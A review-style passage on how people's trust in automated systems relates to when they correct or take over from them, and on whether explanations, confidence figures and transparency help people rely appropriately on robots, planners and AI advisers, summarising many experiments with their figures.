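A driving simulator experiment with 40 people gives better evidence that trust delays takeovers. Some participants read an introduction meant to raise their trust in an automated car, and others read one meant to lower it. In an emergency, the first group took control an average of 1.15 seconds later. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. The drivers with more trust had also spent less time looking at the road, so they may have noticed the danger later instead of deciding to wait. Similarly, experienced users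 of coding agents approve more of an agent's actions automatically.

In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers in a simulator reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often when the risk was high. The danger may have caused both the lower trust and the extra takeovers. A program that treated every takeover as a sign of distrust could then rate a policy as bad when a dangerous road had caused the takeovers.

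In some settings, trust may even lead operators to intervene earlier. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports from the team's earlier work that people corrected a robot earlier when it seemed more competent, sometimes when it needed no correction. The team did not equate competence with trust, but an operator who expects a robot to do well may find a small deviation more surprising.

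If the loop does exist, it probably limits itself. The drivers in Ebinger's study lost trust as soon as the automation failed, then fully regained it afterwards. If a policy got noticeably worse, its operator would presumably become more alert and take over earlier again. Performance would more likely level off at a point the operator finds tolerable.

Waiting can also be the right decision. If a car corrects nine out of ten small drifts by itself, an operator who waits will interrupt far less often, and that trust may be appropriate. But on the tenth drift, the operator takes over late, which produces a poor training example. An operator who wants the best training data should therefore sometimes take over even when the car would probably have corrected itself.

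## A face detector whose users were asked to correct it

The timing of a correction may reveal how much an operator trusts a machine, but correcting the machine may also change that trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less, whether or not it improved. They had expected trust to rise if people saw the system improve after their corrections and to fall if it didn't, much as members of a team trust a leader more if the leader considers their suggestions and less if the leader ignores them.

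### Ninety images with 18 errors

In the experiment, 153 online workers each reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. The detector had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but sometimes it had missed a face or put a box around something else.

About half the participants corrected these errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the detector would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

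The detector was simulated and never learned anything. The researchers placed all the boxes by hand, so they could decide how the detector's accuracy changed. For some people it rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 errors in total. Neither the user nor the detector could take control from the other, so this was not a mixed-initiative system in Jiang and Arkin's sense, although the paper uses the term.

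Participants estimated the detector's accuracy after each round. At the end they rated three statements, such as "The system performs reliably," from 1 to 7, and the study averaged these ratings to measure trust. Participants who had corrected the boxes reported significantly less trust and gave significantly lower estimates of accuracy than those who had not. Correcting accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (eta squared = 0.049) and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates (eta squared = 0.035). The gap in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen participant who had made corrections would report less trust than a randomly chosen one who had not about 62% of the time.

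People noticed whether the detector was getting better or worse, but their final trust did not differ significantly between a detector that finished at 90% accuracy and one that finished at 70%. That is reasonable if they were rating its performance across all 90 images, since every version made 18 errors. But someone about to use the detector should care more about the last round.

### Attention, effort or disappointment

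Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting errors made the errors more memorable. Both groups had to spot errors, but only one had to correct them, and images the detector got right needed only a quick confirmation. This would explain why those who made corrections also gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy.

They may also have found the work a nuisance. Annoyance could lower a trust rating, though it is less clear why it would lower an estimate of how many images the detector got right. The experiment cannot separate the effects of effort and attention, because the images with errors also took the most work.

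People may also have been disappointed that their corrections achieved so little. If so, trust should have fallen less when the detector improved, but the researchers found no significant difference. With only about 25 people in each of the six groups, they could easily have missed one.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the disappointment explanation more directly. They used the same simulated detector, always at 80% accuracy, with 107 people. Some corrected the boxes and others only marked images right or wrong, and within each group only some were meant to believe that the detector was learning. Trust and estimates of accuracy did not differ significantly between those meant to believe this and the rest, which counts against disappointment as the cause. But those meant to believe it rated the statement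 that the system correctly used their feedback at only 4.71 out of 7 on average, so many may not have expected enough to be disappointed.

The same experiment also weakens the original finding. According to its abstract, correcting lowered trust, but the trust ratings show no significant difference, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. Participants who corrected boxes did view the detector's change over time more negatively. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 data, so this was not an independent replication. It does not refute the 2020 result either, because an experiment of this size would miss an effect as large as the original one about a third of the time.

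In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, a program sorted 45 textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some people only reviewed the results, some corrected the program's decisions, and some also rewrote the list of words. Trust did not differ significantly between these groups in either experiment. Rewriting the list is more work than deleting a box, so effort alone probably does not explain the earlier fall in trust.

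Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words feels like shaping the program because people can reasonably disagree about which words matter, whereas a missed face is simply a mistake. That may be right, but the text program, unlike the face detector, also gave people some insight into its decisions. The experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

On average, people also thought that the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better, although both had stayed at 80%.

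### Forecasts that people may adjust

Unlike the face-detector experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) let participants choose whether to use an algorithm. They forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more money for better forecasts. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how far participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

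| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (288 people in a laboratory)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| **Experiment 2 (816 people online)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In the first experiment, another group saw all the model's forecasts and could change them freely, so its members did not have to make that choice.

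The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. With an allowance of 2 percentiles, even a person who always adjusted in the right direction could cut the average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5. People with this allowance used 1.33 percentiles of it on average. They still made better forecasts than people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had previously had to accept its forecasts. Those who had been able to adjust the model were also more confident in it relative to themselves. But the people who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they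 had not seen how poor their forecasts might be.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different task, in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Again, more people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Showing them charts of how the model worked had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

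In all these experiments, an adjustment changed one forecast, and the model did not learn from it. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person. The share of people who chose those forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles. People seem to want some say in the result, whether a model or a person made the original forecast.

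### Feedback on an email sorter

Also in 2020, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails into hockey and baseball with a model's help (*No Explainability without Accountability*). They ran one experiment with a weak model (76.5% accurate) and one with a strong model (94.4%), with 180 people in each. Participants reviewed 20 emails and either gave no feedback, confirmed or corrected the model's label, or named the three words that should have decided it. Half of them also saw the three words that had most influenced the model.

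With the weak model, both kinds of feedback increased trust. But perceived accuracy, which studies often treat as a stand-in for trust, was lower among people who named words than among people who gave no feedback.

Feedback had no clear overall effect on trust in the strong model. People who had to name words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw the model's words. They may have disliked giving detailed advice without knowing what the model had got wrong.

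This model did not learn during the experiment either, but participants who gave feedback believed it would learn after the 20 emails. In the weak-model experiment, 82% of them expected it to correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. They also rated the statement "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails," which they could easily have taken to mean the improved version. In the 2020 face-detector experiment, people gave their ratings after seeing the results of the supposed updates. This difference may be one reason feedback raised trust in the email sorter and lowered it in the face detector.

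The optimism was partly justified. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback to the weak model, its accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points with corrected labels and 9.7 with suggested words. But 53% of the people who gave no feedback also expected the model to fix its earlier mistake, even though it had no feedback to learn from.

### Robots that users train, or think they train

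Yurkovich (2020), in *This Is My Robot*, studied whether US infantry Marines would trust a ground robot more if they had trained it. Forty Marines first drove a virtual version of it in a video game. Nineteen believed the robot was learning from how they played. The other 21 believed engineers had programmed the robot, and used the game only to get to know it. The real robot then searched a courtyard and a building while the Marines counted coloured blocks on another screen.

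A hidden person steered the robot for both groups, and it did not learn from the game. For the 19 supposed trainers, he copied some of their choices, such as how fast to cross the courtyard and whether to peer into a room before entering.

| | Believed they had trained the robot | Believed engineers had programmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Chose autonomous mode over remote control | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
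| Time spent in the game (seconds) | 1,150 | 898 |

Only the difference in playing time was significant. The gap of 20 percentage points in the choice of mode could matter in practice, but with 40 people it could also be chance. Everyone had to use the autonomous mode because the researchers pretended the remote control was broken. Marines who had wanted to steer therefore rated a robot they had not chosen to rely on.

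Gutzwiller and Reeder ran an earlier experiment with a program that did learn. Some people guided it as it developed plans for searching an area, and others then compared these plans with ones the program had developed alone. According to Yurkovich's summary, the second group chose the guided plans more often but trusted them less. Yurkovich thinks this lower trust may be because they hadn't guided the plans themselves. In *Dancing With Algorithms* (2021), Gutzwiller and Reeder later reported that people preferred behaviour learned with a user's help and also trusted it more.

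Tests with real learning are closer to how an operator would work with a robot arm that trains on corrections. But, as Honeycutt and colleagues point out, people who correct a system that learns often end up with a better system, and the improvement alone could raise their trust. Researchers could separate the effect of correcting a system from the effect of having a better one by giving a copy of each improved system to someone who had not corrected it.

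### Choosing a machine without rating it highly

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate what people think of a machine from whether they use it. Suppose a forecaster expects the model to be off by 18 percentiles and overconfidently expects to be off by only 16 without it. The forecaster will ignore the model. If adjustments are allowed, the forecaster may hope to catch the model's worst mistakes and be off by only 14. The forecaster will then choose the model, but will still expect it to be off by 18 on its own.

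The first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues fit this account. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts more than doubled the share who chose to use it in the first experiment, yet the researchers found no notable differences in people's confidence in it. The people who corrected the face detector might likewise have kept using it despite their lower ratings, because they could fix its errors, but the experiment did not let them choose whether to use it.

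People can become more willing to use a machine without relying on it appropriately. In the third forecasting experiment, more use was a good thing, because people who chose to use only their own judgement in the second round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. But allowing people to adjust the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles, which can correct very little, raised the share using it from 47% to 68%. If it did the same for a model that was worse than its users, the feeling of control would lead them to rely on it too much.

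## Scouting robots and vehicle planners that give reasons for each recommendation

Letting people overrule a machine can make them more willing to use it, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad, which a justification might do. If a scouting robot reports that a building is safe but also reports that its microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the person about to go in has a reason to doubt the safety report. Two teams that included US Army researchers tested this idea in military simulations. In both, a machine made recommendations, a person decided, and the experimenters varied how much of the reasoning behind each recommendation the machine displayed. Neither machine could take control, so these were advice systems rather than mixed-initiative ones by Jiang and Arkin's definition.

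In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) paired online participants with a virtual robot to search a foreign town. The robot scanned each of eight buildings for chemical weapons, gunmen and suspicious talk, then declared it safe or dangerous. The person chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

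### From a probability to a sentence

The robot makes its decisions with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The model contains the possible states of the world, the robot's actions and their likely effects, how often each sensor gives each reading in each state, and a reward for each outcome. The robot uses its sensor readings to calculate how probable each hidden state is. It then makes the declaration with the highest expected reward, weighing the teammate's health against lost time.

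The software generates a justification by inserting parts of this model into prepared sentences. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) gives the formulas and several sample messages, including one about a doctor's office that the robot rates as 67% likely to be safe.

The following numbers, mostly made up, show how the robot could arrive at that figure. Suppose it starts with a 25% probability that there are gunmen in the office, or odds of 1 to 3. Its camera detects nothing. The camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and detects nothing in 90% of buildings without them, so this reading is a third as likely with gunmen as without. The odds fall to 1 to 9. Then the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation, which happens in 90% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of those without. That is 4.5 times as likely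 with gunmen, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2. The probability of gunmen is now 33%, so the probability that the office is safe is 67%.

| Part of the model | What the robot can report |
|---|---|
| Its decision | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Probability of the hidden state | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Likely outcome | A 33% chance of injury without protective gear |
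| Sensor reading | The microphone picked up a suspicious conversation |
| Sensor reliability | The camera misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Goals | The gear will slow you down a little |

The chance of injury is the probability of each state multiplied by the chance of injury in that state, added up over all states. If gunmen always injure an unprotected person, that person's chance of injury is 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0 = 0.33.

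The number can change what the person should do, and someone who hears only "safe" cannot work out whether to wear the gear. In a later version of the simulation, an injury delayed the team by three minutes, and the gear took 40 seconds to put on and take off. With a 33% chance of danger, going in unprotected adds an average delay of 60 seconds, so the person should wear the gear even though the robot has declared the building safe. The gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 40/180, or 22%, the same kind of threshold that LookOut used.

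These sentences report the robot's actual calculation, whereas the reasons that image and text models give may not match how they reached their answers. But a faithful report can still mislead. If the camera is broken and never detects anything, the lack of a detection is not evidence that the office is safe. The odds of gunmen should then be 4.5 to 3, or a 60% chance. A robot whose model assumes a working camera would still report that it was 67% confident the office was safe.

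### Reasons that people could act on

Each participant completed three missions with one robot. Some had a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. This robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time. Participants learned whether their robot had been right as soon as they entered a building.

In the first round of the experiment, the robot either gave no reason or reported the readings of its chemical sensor and camera. These two readings had little effect, so Wang and colleagues added two more kinds of message in a second round. One also included what the microphone had picked up, and the other gave only the robot's confidence. The analysis covers 202 people across both rounds. The results for the faulty robot were:

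| | No reason | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

A person who followed every recommendation would have been correct about 83% of the time. People who got no reasons did worse, and those who got three sensor readings or a confidence figure did better.

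Wang and colleagues think the two-sensor message failed because it did not help people decide what to do. Someone who doubts the camera still doesn't know whether there are gunmen when it detects none. The microphone helped by providing separate evidence of the same danger. The confidence figure also helped, because it fell when the sensors disagreed and people could turn it into a rule, such as wearing the gear whenever confidence was below 75%.

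With the reliable robot, reasons made no significant difference. People followed 93.4% of its recommendations without reasons, 93.0% with three sensor readings and 87.8% with a confidence figure. There was little room for improvement, and a low confidence figure may have led some people to reject correct advice.

The comparison is weakened because the more useful messages appeared only in the second round. Even with the reliable robot, success rates were 91.7% and 94.7% for the second-round messages, compared with 77.4% for no reasons in the first round, although people's decisions were no more accurate. The difference in success rates was not significant, but something other than the reasons may have made the second round easier.

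The researchers assigned 100 people to the second-round robots, but some dropped out and only 81 are in the analysis. If those who struggled were more likely to quit, the averages for these groups are too high. Dropout is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though, because even if the missing people had decided by coin toss, the share of correct decisions with the faulty robot would have been around 80%, compared with 72% for people who got no reasons.

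The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When the faulty robot gave useful reasons, people rated its ability at about 6.1 out of 7, almost as high as the 6.2 to 6.6 they gave the robot that was always right. That looks like too much trust in a robot that is wrong one time in six. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it because its messages made it more useful. The two-sensor result supports this, since reasons that did not help people decide did not raise trust either. In an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an unreliable aid more after learning in advance why it might make mistakes, although this did not help them spot particular mistakes.

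In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. By the third mission, people's trust correlated more strongly with how many correct decisions they had made (0.54) than with how often they had followed the robot (0.28). The people who trusted the robot most had ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right.

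### More trust but fewer recommendations followed

In the next experiment, people followed the robot less often when it gave reasons, yet trusted it more. For *Is It My Looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military college. Each completed eight missions with different versions of the robot, half of which reported their confidence. Every mission had 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three of them. The team had ten minutes, and putting the gear on and taking it off for every building would have used all of that time.

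| | Decision only | Decision and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| "I understand" ratings (out of 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty parts correctly | 41.4% | 27.5% |

The researchers point out that 78.9% is close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. That match alone does not show appropriate reliance.

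The other figures do show it. Correct decisions include right recommendations that people followed and wrong ones they overrode. Recommendations followed include both right and wrong ones. Subtracting one from the other gives

correct decisions − recommendations followed = wrong ones overridden − wrong ones followed

When the robot gave only its decision, this difference was 69.0 − 89.3 = −20.3 percentage points. Only 20% of the recommendations were wrong, so people must have followed nearly all of the wrong ones. With the confidence figure, the difference was +6.2 points. Over-reliance fell, because people now overrode wrong recommendations in about 13 of every 100 decisions and followed them in about 7, catching about two-thirds of the errors. Under-reliance also fell slightly, with people overriding correct recommendations in about 8 of every 100 decisions instead of 11.

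However, the students got worse at working out what was wrong with the robot, even though they felt they understood it better. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who had the confidence figure relied on it and stopped looking for the cause of the errors, while those without it had to learn from experience. The figure may be enough for deciding whether to wear the gear, but it would be less useful to someone who had to repair the robot or notice that the figure had become unreliable.

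Half of the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. The students never saw an updated robot, so they could not find out whether the promise was kept.

### A planner with three levels of information

Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of reasons. Another line of research asks how much information an operator needs, and often uses the model that Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. In this field, transparency means how well an operator can understand what a machine is doing and why. The model has three levels:

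1. What the machine is doing, including its goal, its current state and the action it proposes.
2. Why it proposes that action, including the constraints and trade-offs it has considered.
3. What it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

The levels follow an older account of how people keep track of a situation. A fighter pilot, for example, first notices three enemy aircraft, then works out what their positions mean, and finally predicts whether they will attack.

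*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with a planner for several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the planner proposed two plans and recommended Plan A, and the participant could accept it or choose Plan B. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of information. In three of each eight, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted.

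At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The next level added reasons based on factors such as speed, coverage and what each vehicle could do. The highest level also told participants what was uncertain, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those rates, given that each set of eight recommendations had five right and three wrong.

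| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All recommendations accepted | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 80% | 86% |

People accepted about the same share of recommendations at every level, but they became much better at choosing which ones to accept. Adding reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones, perhaps because it gave them something to check against the outside information.

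The extra information did not increase workload or response time. Operators trusted the planner's decisions more when it showed all three levels of information than when it showed the plan alone. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because everything the planner displayed was accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. A real planner with an out-of-date map could give a bad recommendation and a convincing but false reason for it.

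Each person saw three wrong recommendations per level, so individual rejection rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The planner was also wrong so often that it made sense to check every plan. If it were wrong once in a thousand missions, operators might soon stop reading its statements about uncertainty.

### When more information did not help

In follow-up experiments, giving some reasoning usually helped, but the results differ on how much to add. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, an agent advised people on rerouting a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When it also showed how old that information was, the number rose again. Trust ratings did not differ clearly between the three versions but were lowest with the reason alone, so a designer who chose the version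 with the highest rating would have picked one that led to more errors.

The age of a report could help someone who knows how quickly fog clears. Wright and colleagues thought including it had made the advice more ambiguous, since it did not show whether the agent was more or less certain. The scouting robot's two-sensor message similarly gave people more information without making it clearer what they should do.

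Displaying uncertainty also had mixed results. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They understood its reasoning better and trusted it more when it displayed its predicted outcome and its reasons than when it displayed its reasons alone. When it displayed uncertainty as well, neither understanding nor trust was significantly higher than with reasons alone. Stowers and colleagues tested a vehicle planner much like Mercado's. People accepted correct recommendations most often when it displayed uncertainty, but rated that version the least usable. The researchers did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

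The experiments' fullest displays also showed different kinds of information, including predicted outcomes, uncertainty and the age of a report. When one of these displays fails and another works, the type of information may matter more than the amount.

Later reviews are fairly positive about transparency. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites their review and others as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or raising their workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) also cites exceptions, including studies that found no benefit and at least one in which people became too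 inclined to agree with the machine.

The 2024 study also included its own experiment with unmanned vehicles. Transparency made people more accurate, but telling them how confident the automation was did not. This seems to contradict the scouting-robot results. Perhaps a single confidence figure was valuable to people outside a building because they had almost nothing but the robot's message to go on, while operators comparing vehicle plans usually have other information to weigh. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

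Most participants in the scouting-robot experiments had no relevant experience, and only one of the 202 online participants was on active military service. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, instead tested 34 ship navigators, who interpreted information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), van de Merwe's dissertation on such systems, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. This suggests that transparency matters for professionals too, but interpreting a display is easier than deciding whether to overrule a system when a collision is possible.

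The simulations also made it unusually easy to learn when to trust the machine. People who worked with the scouting robot found out within seconds whether each building was dangerous, so they could learn how often the robot was right when its confidence was 67%. Control room operators who reject a recommendation may never learn what would have happened if they had followed it, which would make it much harder for them to notice that a machine's confidence was too high.

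## Advice systems that explain each answer

Unlike the scouting robot, many machines that give reasons do not report their actual calculation, and their users may never learn whether the advice was right. For example, if someone asks a language model whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, the model gives an answer and a fluent paragraph supporting it.

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In every experiment in this section, the machine advises and the person decides.

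### Explanations that increased agreement

In early studies, people who received explained recommendations often did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the machine alone would have done better still. In one earlier experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% right with explained advice, while the machine got 87% right by itself. When the machine is that much more accurate, people can raise their score just by agreeing with it more often.

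Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the machine were about equally good. In two of them, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The machine was right about 84% of the reviews, and unaided people in pilot studies were right about 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task had 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The machine got 65% right and people got 67%.

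The study recruited 1,626 online workers, with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. The rest saw the machine's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words supporting the machine's answer or the words supporting each possible answer, in different colours. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the option the machine recommended, and made it equally polished when that option was wrong.

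The machine's advice made people more accurate. On beer reviews, people who saw the machine's answer and confidence got 89% right, which was better than the machine alone or unaided people (82%). People who also saw highlighted words got 88% right. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall scores hide these opposite effects. The machine is right on about 42 of 50 reviews and wrong on about 8. If explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 and lowered it by 10 points on the 8, people would gain 0.84 right answers and lose 0.8, so their total would barely change.

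Book reviews were an exception, because explanations there improved accuracy by about 5% when the machine was wrong. Most of the machine's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to rely on it less.

Researchers also tried showing evidence for two possible answers only when the machine's confidence was low. People agreed with the machine less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Someone who doubts the machine's answer to an LSAT question still has to work out which of the other options is right.

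Since the comparison group saw a confidence figure, the experiment doesn't show how explanations compare with a bare answer. Several later experiments do.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of checking it. They therefore expect an explanation to reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

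Suppose a person earns 10 cents for each right answer, the machine is right 80% of the time, and a careful check always reveals the right answer. Accepting every answer earns 8 cents on average. Checking earns 10 cents minus the effort, so it is worthwhile if the effort feels like less than 2 cents. In general, a person should check if

effort < (1 − *a*) × *r*

where *a* is the machine's accuracy and *r* is the reward for a right answer. The table applies this rule to a program that recommends an exit from a maze and may also show the route. The amounts, in cents, are made up.

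| Maze and explanation | Gain from checking | Effort without explanation | Effort with explanation | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted route | 2 | 1 | 1 | Check in both cases |
| Large maze, highlighted route | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | Check only with the explanation |
| Large maze, route described in words | 2 | 8 | 7 | Accept in both cases |
| Large maze, highlighted route, reward of 50 cents | 10 | 8 | 1.5 | Check in both cases |

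Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five studies, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it showed went through a wall.

A highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer.

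People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or earn fewer credits and see its route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits to see a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

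This account could explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. People needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words saved them little work. Checking an argument about an LSAT question may take as much thought as answering the question.

But the mazes were unusually well suited to explanations. Every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could see, whereas the arguments for wrong LSAT answers had no such obvious flaw. A real system's explanation may contain an error that only an expert would notice, or one that nobody could detect from the text alone.

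The rule also implies that people will check less as machines improve. At 99% accuracy, checking gains only 0.1 cents out of 10, so even a quick look may not seem worthwhile. Skipping the check could be sensible for a worker paid by the answer but bad for the patient or customer who suffers from the remaining errors.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making the advice easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements with estimates of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction.

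Some people saw the advice and explanation at once. Others made a decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw the advice only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled these three delayed designs for their main comparison and later found no significant differences between them.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Delayed or on request |
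|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right choice overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The delayed designs reduced over-reliance, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given none. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures imply that accuracy when the advice was correct fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have relied less on the advice without getting much better at judging when to follow it.

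The delayed designs reduced satisfaction less than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated them significantly more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Trust was lower with the delayed designs (3.72 versus 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 versus 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The reported trade-off is based mainly on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when its advice was wrong. They may have liked it because they did not notice its mistakes.

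The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, the share of them who still chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity in mid-2024, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

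| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy on the right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of unaided people got right, which is why people agreed more with bare answers that were wrong.

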